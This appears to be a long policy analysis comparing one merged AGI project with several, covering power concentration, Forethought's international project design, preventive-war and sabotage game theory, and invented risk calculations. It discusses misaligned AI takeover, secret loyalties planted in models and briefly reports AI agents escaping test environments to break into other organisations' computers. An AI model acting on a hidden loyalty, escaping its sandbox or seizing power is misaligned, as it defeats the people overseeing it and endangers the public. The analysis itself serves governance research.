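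Some people think attack will be so much easier than defense that only a monopoly on advanced AI can keep anyone safe. They expect AI to make it possible to design cheap weapons that nobody can stop. Deterrence can work between a few states, but it fails when thousands of groups have such weapons and some of them don't mind dying. The only protection, in their view, is to stop the means of making these weapons from spreading. This has to happen early, because the cost of training a system of any given ability keeps falling. Whoever enforces it also has to be stronger than everybody else. In one version of the argument, the American and Chinese governments take over their countries' AI companies and together prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

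Supporters of this argument can admit that their proposal would put everyone at the mercy of a few people. They reply that, in such a rich world, a ruling group could give everybody else a very good life with a tiny part of its wealth, so only some of its members would need to be slightly generous. If other members wanted to get rid of the rest of humanity, the generous ones could threaten to retaliate with the same unstoppable weapons.

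If such weapons are coming, the case for controlling who can train and use the most dangerous systems is strong, but that control doesn't require a single owner. Treaties, inspections and pressure have helped keep most states from building nuclear weapons without giving any one state a monopoly. A few licensed companies under a strict inspector might be enough. Each additional company would give thieves another target, however. Power would be less concentrated than under a single owner, but still concentrated to some degree, because the inspector would need a lot of it.

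The claim that ordinary people would be fine is much less convincing, because it assumes that the ruling group would keep sharing power. A member who had secretly gained the loyalty of everyone's AI systems could remove the generous members before they could retaliate, and nobody else could then insist on their share.

Even a monopoly that begins with good intentions might not keep them. People behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can object, refuse to help or leave. Someone with overwhelming power doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so this pressure disappears. A monopoly would also attract people who want power for its own sake. And many people would consider the arrangement wrong however well it treated them, because their rights would depend on its goodwill, as they would under a kind but absolute monarch.

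A coalition of governments would be more legitimate than one company or country, particularly if its citizens had agreed to it, though they might not have time to do so during an intelligence explosion. Three independent projects would also be better than one on this count, although their executives could still make a deal with one another.

### What could restrain a project that is already powerful

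Competition restrains a company because customers can go elsewhere, whereas a rule restrains a monopoly only while somebody enforces it. Forethought's note makes this point about every attempt to build checks and balances into a single project. A good test of the main proposals is whether somebody would keep enforcing their rules.

A single project could be limited to safety tests and pre-training, the expensive first stage of training, while five or more private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. The project would not be allowed to sell products, charge monopoly prices or lobby politicians. This would spread the profits and give the public better access to AI. But the project would still have the strongest models, including those that do AI research, before anyone else. A hidden loyalty that it added in pre-training might also survive in every company's products.

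The companies would have a lot of money at stake, so they would object loudly if the project stopped supplying them. They could complain to Congress or sue. That might stop an ambitious director, but courts can't enforce their orders by force, so a president who was part of the plot could ignore them.

**Forced sale of older weights.** Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold a year, buyers would be a year behind, or only about five weeks behind if research sped up tenfold. The rule limits the leader's capability advantage, which is what someone plotting a power grab needs, and this limit doesn't weaken when progress speeds up.

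This proposal would also be easier to enforce because, if the leader stopped selling, the buyers would already have systems nearly as good and could help the government respond. But the regulator would have to know how good the leader's best secret model was, and the buyers would need enough chips to run what they bought. The weights might also contain a hidden loyalty, which the sale would spread. If attack is easier than defense, more copies of a dangerous model would mean more chances for someone to steal it.

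Forethought thinks that forced sales, outside oversight and cheap public access could together make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. That seems optimistic if a small lead is enough for one, since a tenfold advantage might then be decisive.

Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all major parties, the courts and independent auditors to know what a project's systems can do and who is using them. They also want several people to review all the code and separate teams to control different stages of development, even when AI could do all the work. The project would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether someone had altered the model. AI systems would alert outsiders if a user asked for help with a coup.

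A powerful project could eventually dismiss all these people. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader who wanted to remove the checks would have to fight everyone who benefited from them, and that some checks can't be changed unless two parties agree. For example, a government can't change the terms on which a company supplies it with AI without the company's consent. That protection would disappear if the government ran the only project, because it would be its own supplier.

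The AI systems could do some of the enforcing. If they reliably refused to help with a coup, they would protect the state even when the project was stronger than any outside body. This protection fails if someone can use a version without the restrictions. Developers make such versions for research and testing, and senior executives are best able to demand one. A project could avoid making them, or require several people's permission for each use, but it would have to adopt these rules before its leader had a reason to resist them.

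**An international project with divided votes.** The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that follow the rules would share 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies couldn't vote.

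The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other members could therefore stop an American president from making the AI loyal to the United States. But the president could also veto any major decision, because the other members' 48 percent would fall short of two thirds.

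The requirement for six founders could be all that stops the United States from making major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the count left out shares without votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is more than two thirds. The requirement means it would still need five other founders, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

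Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and the typical member of a group is even less likely to. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be below 0.1 percent. But that benefit depends on which decisions the group makes together. The list of major decisions doesn't mention who may use a model inside the project before its release, which is the access a plotter would want most. If this counted as an ordinary decision, the risk would still be 10 percent, the chance that the American leader wanted to be a dictator.

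Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have switches that could shut the data centers down. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would make it hard to steal a stored model. They would do less against soldiers who took over an American data center while the model was running, because a running model needs weights that the chips can read. The soldiers might also disable the switches before anyone abroad used them.

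The other founders' strongest threat would be to stop supplying chips and the machines that make them. This would be very effective while the project was still growing, but much less so once it had all the chips it needed, so the founders would have to notice a takeover early and be willing to act on it. China could buy shares, but it would have no founder's vote and no access to the switches. If it stayed outside and agreed to stop training frontier models, it would have to trust the project's promise not to use AI against its sovereignty.

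## Rival states, preventive attack and sabotage

If an American-led project promised to respect China's sovereignty, China would have to place a great deal of trust in that promise, because the project could safely break it once it was far enough ahead. Any country that tries to build a long lead in AI has the same problem. Those who want the United States to try anyway think the alternatives are worse.

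### The case for a national lead

Aschenbrenner's military argument in *Situational Awareness* depends on superintelligence greatly speeding up research. He thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might become a lead of decades in weapons. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died.

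The Gulf War is a favorable example for Aschenbrenner. The coalition had spent decades building the weapons it used, whereas a country with a one-year lead might have brilliant designs but hardly any weapons. He expects robots to build the factories, but that would also take time. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even after its defeat Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner also fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings. An obedient robot army and police force would end that worry, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, so a dictatorship might last forever. He wants societies to be able to notice and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent, though he doesn't claim to know which values are right. This is a good argument against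 anyone having such power, including an American president.

His last reason is safety. A long lead would give the leader time for alignment research and let the United States set rules for everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals is fanciful. Arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, but a country that broke an AI treaty and got months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. America would leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

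China would have to do nothing while its defeat became certain, then trust the promises of a country that no longer needed its cooperation. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner too readily assumes that China won't attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the government at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won, but they see little sign of that in an administration that talks about global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment.

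### Whether merging projects would widen the lead over China

A country can hold a lead over its rivals without a single national project. Merging the American companies would remove the leading company's closest competitors, but it would put the best American model further ahead of the best Chinese one only if the merged project made faster progress than the companies did separately.

A merged project might do research faster than the separate companies, because it could pool their chips, share their discoveries and avoid duplicate experiments. But five times as many chips wouldn't make research five times faster, and the merger would take time. Staff might leave, officials might insist on approving decisions that engineers used to make quickly themselves, and the project might abandon a method that one of the companies would have shown to work.

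Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of China and both countries are progressing at the same pace. A merger stops American progress for three months while people and chips move, then makes it 50 percent faster. The lead falls to three months and takes another six months to return to six. Two years after the merger began, the lead is 13.5 months. If AGI arrives within the first nine months, the lead at that point will be shorter than it would have been without the merger.

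China's response could change this result completely. If the merger provokes China into working 25 percent faster from the start, the United States is ahead after two years by 7.5 months of progress at China's old pace. China would cover that in six months at its new pace, so the lead is no longer than it was before the merger. But if China was going to speed up by 25 percent anyway, it would have caught up by then without the merger, so the merger has saved a six-month lead.

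Whether a merger helps therefore depends on whether China would speed up without one. Aschenbrenner says the United States should assume that China will speed up and could be a formidable competitor. In the decade before he wrote, China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Rendall and colleagues reply that China doesn't appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected with the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story of a Chinese race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first,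 and then to copy their work and put the technology to better use.

The evidence that China isn't racing now seems fairly good, but it's a weaker guide to what China would do if AI suddenly became much more powerful. A merger would give China a very visible reason to reconsider.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so states usually have a reason to make a deal instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states sometimes fight even when both sides understand this. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

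In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something of value between them in each period. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it forever. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ from the second period on. B's cost of fighting is c_B, and the unit is what the whole prize is worth for one period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much B values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. B attacks in the first period if

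δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

This already allows for A's best offer, which is to let B have the entire prize for the first period. If the condition holds, even that offer won't make B wait.

Suppose each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and a war would cost B as much as the whole prize is worth for one year. The right side is then 0.01. The states are equally strong today, so p₁ is 50 percent:

| Expected shift | A's later chance of winning (p₂) | δp₂ − p₁ | B's payoff from attacking now | B's best payoff from waiting |
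|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | −0.005 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| Large | 80% | 0.22 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

B waits if it expects the small shift and attacks if it expects the large one. It switches from waiting to attacking when p₂ passes about 57 percent.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A rose from 50 to 80 percent over five years, six points a year, B would never attack, because A could offset each year's change with concessions that year. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. An intelligence explosion could cause an exceptionally large and rapid shift. A common rule that slowed it might therefore make war less likely, even if the same country still finished ahead.

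In this example, doubling the damage war would do to B raises the threshold for p₂ only from about 57 to 58 percent, because A will exploit B's fear of war later if B doesn't fight now. But if that damage exceeded four years' worth of the prize, B would rather give up everything from the second year on than attack, however far it was going to fall behind.

The best reason to doubt that China and the United States would fight over AI is that a nuclear war would be so destructive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop it from doing something apparently harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to prevent. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing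 an intelligence explosion. As an example of a desperate attack, Mueller cites Japan's in 1941, when its leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse.

### Why a false belief is enough

B has to act on its own estimate of p₂, so a mistake can cause a war. Suppose AGI would actually leave the military balance at 50 percent, but B thinks it might be decisive and raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent. In the example above, B attacks if it thinks this is more than one-sixth likely. B could therefore start an unnecessary war even if it were fairly confident that a small lead wouldn't be decisive.

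Serious arguments could lead a government to this belief. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons to expect that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into military dominance. A Chinese official who found this convincing would have a reason to act early, and American politicians keep giving such officials more reasons. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which he presumably meant to encourage Americans, though Chinese officials can read it too.

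Believing that attack beats defense gives a state less reason for preventive attack than expecting to fall behind a rival does. If AI will make it easier for both states to hurt each other, neither necessarily expects its position to worsen over the next year. Each might still want to strike first in a crisis, but that temptation would be the same next year, so it isn't a reason to start a war today.

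Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps is probably right that openness would prevent some mistakes, and it would be better to have it without the speed. But if a small lead really is decisive, an open race would confirm B's worst fear, and a faster race would leave A less time to make concessions that offset its rise.

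### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A state with nuclear weapons can usually prevent its own conquest, even if its army is weak. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would end this protection. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

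Fearon, who developed the model of preventive war, disagrees. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that an attacker would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop every one it launched. Suppose the rival has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent each, the chance that at least one launcher survives is nearly one in five.

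The results might not be independent, since a sensor that can find one launcher might find them all. But the attacker couldn't know in advance whether it would, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together for the first time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success.

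The defender could also make the attack harder without having AGI. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from other networks and send launch orders using random codes printed on paper. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough to protect the attacker from retaliation. A desperate state could smuggle in nuclear bombs, just as smugglers get enormous quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense.

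If these countermeasures work, attack would still beat defense in nuclear war, so a small lead in AI wouldn't be decisive. A country that can't protect its own cities can't safely conquer one that can destroy them. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's or China's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side's willingness to take risks matters at least as much as its strength.

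Preserving deterrence could be dangerous, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country that merely suspects its rival can find its weapons might put them on high alert and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide, and drones or other autonomous weapons could damage command centers before anyone had crossed a clear nuclear red line. Fearon accepts that the arms race to restore deterrence could bring new risks. A world in which great powers hid nuclear bombs in one another's cities would keep the balance but be much more frightening than ours.

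Fearon's argument is most convincing when the lead is a few months, which is too short to build much that could threaten hundreds of hidden weapons. It is less convincing when a superintelligence has had years to work. He excludes some possibilities, such as AI that can control the minds of generals, because he doesn't see what anyone could do about them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They are right, but someone who wants the United States to spend trillions of dollars on a disarming advantage should be able to explain how it would work.

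### Threatening sabotage

A state that can't risk a war might try sabotage instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and go as far as destroying data centers. Each country knows the others would do this, so none tries for a monopoly.

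If it worked, it would have a great advantage over Aschenbrenner's plan, because nobody would have to trust a promise from a country that had already won. It also wouldn't need a treaty. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Sabotage that delayed a project by a month would have to be repeated every month, and the victim would learn from each attack. Intelligence agencies may also misjudge how close a rival is. A bid for dominance is harder to recognize than a nuclear strike, because nobody has defined which training run counts as one. A state might attack too early out of anxiety or, if overconfident, wait until it could no longer stop its rival.

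Secrecy makes retaliation harder too. If a training run fails, its developers may not know whether an enemy or a bug caused it. Mueller explains that threats of punishment do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Threatening to retaliate in kind might also fail to deter a country that is losing the race. If both sides wreck each other's best data centers, the side that was behind has less to lose and may welcome the exchange. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which would carry more risk of starting a war.

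Having more projects makes theft easier but sabotage harder, because a thief needs to succeed against only one project, while a saboteur who wants to stop a country's progress has to stop them all. If each attack has an independent 60 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping a single merged project is 60 percent, but the chance of stopping all three of three separate projects is 22 percent. For anyone who wants to protect the American lead, this is a reason not to merge. Someone who wants MAIM to work might favor a merger, since one large project would be easier for China to watch and threaten, and its vulnerability might reassure Beijing.

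Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself harder to hurt, whoever reaches AGI first. It would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI gives its enemies' armed forces. In Fearon's model, a country that prepares this way has less reason to attack a rival, because the rival's success would shift power less. The strategy doesn't require slowing down or winning, so it is a useful precaution even for someone unsure about everything else in this debate. It wouldn't do much about misalignment.

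### When both sides sabotage each other

Sabotage might also become normal behavior instead of a threat that keeps the peace. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, the United States and China can each sabotage the other. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate. But if they choose only once, each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

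Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs with the same structure to describe racing, in which the order of the numbers matters more than their size:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks or races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 each | 0 for the state, 4 for the rival |
| State attacks or races | 4 for the state, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

Repeating a game like this often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other later. A state that breaks the peace gains one point now but loses one point in every later round if its rival never cooperates again. It should therefore cooperate if the next round is worth at least half as much to it as this one.

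Root, however, finds that repeated play, the prospect of wonder weapons and the option of a preemptive strike all make competition worse. One possible reason repeated play does so is that the game may end before punishment can matter. Suppose the states value the next round at 90 percent of this one, but think there is an even chance that someone will have won for good by then. The next round is then worth only 45 percent as much as this one, and cooperation breaks down. A belief that small leads are decisive would have this effect even if neither side had considered attacking the other's missiles.

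When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, they can create conditions for cooperation. The table helps to explain why. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risks of a race reduce the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1. Cooperation can then survive if the next round is worth at least a third as much as this one, so the two states would now cooperate at 45 percent.

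But lowering the payoff to 1 doesn't change either state's best choice if they choose only once. A state still gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. For much of the argument, they accept that AGI is coming soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. But they argue that a race creates several kinds of catastrophic risk, and good alignment research prevents only one of them. People could also misuse an aligned system, a rival could start a preventive war, or rapid disruptions could pile up until institutions collapse. People might also hand over power to obedient AI systems, one convenient step at a time, until they could no longer take it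 back. If there are five such risks, each with an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23 percent. Solving alignment completely would reduce that only to about 19 percent.

Faster AI might speed up alignment research too, which is a common argument for racing. It can't speed up laws and treaties as much, because legislators have to debate them and governments have to agree. A race also makes some safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous helps only if the developer can stop without losing too much ground to rivals. And if a race doubles the pace of progress, each generation of AI systems has half as long to help with safety research before a more powerful one replaces it.

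These are good reasons to prefer a world in which nobody races, but they are less useful to a country whose rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they don't know what such a country should do, so their case also depends heavily on their claims that a decisive advantage is harder to get than people think and that a country's own behavior affects whether its rival races.

On the first point, they suggest that an advanced AI system might easily defeat today's AI but not a rival only slightly behind it. A country might need to be fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one, and theft and sabotage would make such a lead hard to keep. If the payoff for winning alone is 2 instead of 4, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The argument would fail if one side automated AI research well before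 the other.

On the second claim, Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears and then lose it. They recommend working with China on safety, and sharing solutions to the alignment problem even if China gives nothing in return. Neither country should want the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted the other to lose control of a bomb, so the United States told the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

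The main difficulty with sharing alignment methods is that they make an AI system more useful as well as safer. A dictator's robot army is more dangerous if it reliably does what the dictator wants. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction might keep the methods secret. But if misalignment is likely and one misaligned system could kill everyone, sharing them is clearly in America's interest. America could probably share some methods for detecting dangerous goals without giving away those that most improve performance.

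A country could also try to keep its lead by protecting its model weights and restricting exports of advanced chips. This seems better than speeding up, because it would slow the rival without making the country's own developers less careful. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count efforts to slow a rival as part of racing, and a Chinese government that expected chip controls to leave it permanently behind would have another reason to consider a preventive attack. The case against provoking a race is therefore stronger than the case against having a lead.

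### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*) and Reuters reported the agreement, with the next exchange due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed on the name, but China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

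The incident channel may be the more useful part for now. AI agents have already escaped from American test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. If some of them got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing might think it was the first stage of an attack. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation if they believed it.

A dialogue doesn't solve the commitment problem, because neither country has to accept a limit on what it trains or let the other check. Checking would also be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems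 recognizable. That could reduce suspicion about weapons, but China still couldn't tell how close an American company was to AGI.

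## A worked comparison of one project and three

The safest number of projects can differ for misalignment, power grabs and war, so this section combines all three risks in one calculation. The inputs below are invented for illustration, but they help show which disagreements change the answer.

In this example, a merged project has a 5 percent chance of building a misaligned system and a 15 percent chance of a power grab by the people who control it. Each of three separate projects has an 8 percent chance of misalignment, because competition makes it hurry, and a 4 percent chance of a power grab, because rivals make one harder and less tempting. Either failure causes a catastrophe unless other projects stop it. The starting assumptions are that all these chances are independent and that both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad.

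### Three cases

The merged project avoids both failures with a probability of 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 percent. Its total risk is 19 percent in every case, because no other project could stop it. The risk from three projects depends on what the others can do about a failure:

| Condition | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Defense holds, and harm takes two projects failing in the same way | 19% | 2% |
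| Attack beats defense, and any failure is enough | 19% | 31% |
| A small lead is decisive, and only the winner counts | 19% | 22% |

If defense holds, the chance that at least two of the three projects build misaligned systems is 1.8 percent, and the chance of at least two power grabs is 0.5 percent, for a total of 2.3 percent. The total rises to 3.8 percent if a misaligned system in one project and a power grab in another are also enough to cause a catastrophe. The 4 percent chance of a power grab in each project may already account for everything rivals can do to stop it. If so, a single power grab should count as a catastrophe, and the total is 13 percent, which is still lower than the merged project's.

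If any failure is enough, each project avoids both misalignment and a coup with a probability of 0.92 × 0.96, or 88.3 percent, and all three do so only 69 percent of the time. Misalignment alone gives three projects a 22 percent risk, so they would be more dangerous than one even if rivalry prevented every coup. A conjecture in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that any failure is enough. The conjecture is that if even one of several AGIs would gain by confronting humans, some conflict is unavoidable. But the paper's formal results cover only one AGI and one group of humans, and the other systems might win such a conflict.

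If a small lead is decisive, the winner's rivals can no longer restrain it, so the chance that it seizes power goes back up to 15 percent. The chance of misalignment is still 8 percent, because the winner had to race to win. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.92 × 0.85, or about 22 percent.

If a small lead is decisive, the main arguments for and against having several projects therefore both fail. The losers' systems no longer add to the danger, and the losers no longer protect anyone from the winner. The whole difference between 19 and 22 percent comes from the effect of racing on the winner's own safety.

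This result holds only if the winner stops later projects from building dangerous systems. If the winner has enough power to take over its own country but lets the other two projects continue, and attack beats defense, the total risk includes all three projects' chances of misalignment and the winner's unrestrained chance of a coup. That total is 34 percent, the worst result so far.

### When failures are linked

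Projects that use the same methods may fail together. Suppose that, for each kind of failure, the three projects all fail or all avoid it together half the time and are independent the other half. When any failure is enough, the risk from three projects then falls from 31 to 22 percent, only slightly above the risk from one. The two risks would be equal if the three projects had the same outcome in this way about 62 percent of the time instead of half. When defense holds, the half-the-time assumption raises the risk from three projects, from 2 to 7 percent.

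The risk of a coup is probably less closely linked across projects than the risk of misalignment. Davidson made this point in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), which The Cognitive Revolution republished with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Companies share training methods, but one chief executive's decision to install a secret loyalty is weak evidence of what the others have done. If fates are half-shared only for misalignment, the risk from three projects is 25 percent.

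The two kinds of failure may also depend on each other within a project. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI may take over, while an aligned one gives the people who control it more power than anyone can be trusted with. Better alignment could therefore raise the risk of a power grab. If the merged project halved its chance of misalignment to 2.5 percent but its chance of a power grab rose from 15 to just over 17 percent, its overall risk would stay the same.

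In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson doubted that alignment research makes coups much more likely. A president who knew that an AI system was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, but one who wrongly thought it was aligned might do so, and the AI could later replace him. The same event would then involve both a coup and a misaligned system, so the calculation would count some catastrophes twice. In the extreme case, the less likely failure happens only together with the more likely one. The merged project's risk then falls to 15 percent, and the risk from three projects falls to 22 percent if any failure is enough. If a small lead is decisive, both arrangements have a 15 percent risk.

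### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives the value at which the safer arrangement changes if everything else stays the same:

| Input and starting value | Defense holds | Any failure is enough | A small lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged project's misalignment, 5% | Three are always safer | Three are safer above 19% | Three are safer above 8% |
| Merged project's power grab, 15% | Three are always safer | Three are safer above 27% | One is always safer |
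| Misalignment in each of three, 8% | One is safer above 28% | Three are safer below 3% | Three are safer below 5% |
| Power grab in each of three, 4% | One is safer above 27% | One is always safer | Not used |

When a small lead is decisive, the merged project's chance of a power grab doesn't affect the ranking, because the winner of a three-way race has the same chance. Rivals may still restrain the winner a little, for example by warning the government before they fall too far behind. If that lowered the winner's chance of a power grab from 15 to 12 percent, three projects would be slightly safer than one.

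The result when defense holds would change only if the risks for each of the three projects were several times larger. A difference of three percentage points could change the result when a small lead is decisive, and our uncertainty about any of these numbers is much larger than that.

Whether attack is easier than defense matters more than most of the inputs. Real defenses would probably work some of the time. With the starting inputs, three projects are safer than one if the other two can contain a failure in the third at least 43 percent of the time. If merging did nothing for alignment, so that each of the three projects had the same 5 percent chance of misalignment as the single project, 23 percent would be enough.

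Some people think a coup would be much less bad than a misaligned takeover, because at least some humans would remain in charge. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that seizing one government is far from making every important decision in the world. But giving coups less weight doesn't change any of the rankings. If a coup is only a tenth as bad as a misaligned takeover, the merged project's expected harm is equivalent to a 6 percent chance of a misaligned takeover. For three projects, the equivalent is 2 percent if defense holds, 23 percent if any failure is enough, and 9 percent if a small lead is decisive. When any failure is enough, the ranking reverses only if a coup is more than three times as bad as a misaligned takeover.

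### Adding war between states

A merger might also change the chance of a war as disastrous as the other outcomes. If that chance is w, the probability of avoiding everything is (1 − w) times the probability of avoiding the first two risks. For each ranking, we can give the safer arrangement a chance of war and see how large it has to be before the other arrangement, with no chance of war, is equally safe:

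| Condition | Safer before war is included | Extra war risk that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Defense holds | Three | 17 points |
| Any failure is enough | One | 15 points |
| Any failure is enough, with half-shared fates | One | 3 points |
| A small lead is decisive | One | 3 points |

If both arrangements already have some chance of war, the required difference is a little smaller. If war is only half as bad as the other outcomes, the required difference roughly doubles.

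Merging companies is unlikely by itself to raise the chance of such a war by 15 points. An increase of 3 points is more plausible, especially when a small lead is decisive, because a rival that expects to be dominated has the strongest reason to attack before it is too late. This seriously weakens the argument that merging is better when a small lead is decisive, since the same condition makes the merger more provocative.

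The risk of war between AI systems counts against having several projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one, but they accept that a high enough chance of persistent conflict would make it safer to gamble once on a single system. They don't estimate the chance of such conflict. In the calculation, it would have to be about 17 percentage points higher with three projects than with one to reverse the ranking when defense holds.

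### Published probabilities

The inputs can't be checked directly against published estimates, because most of those are for the world or a country rather than a single project. Estimates of misalignment also vary widely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that scientists have little consensus on how hard alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

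| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hadshar and Davidson for Forethought, December 2024 | Catastrophe from misalignment, for the whole world | Below 10% |
| Davidson, in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | About 10% |
| Davidson, in the same interview | The same, from existing political trends without AI | About 2% |
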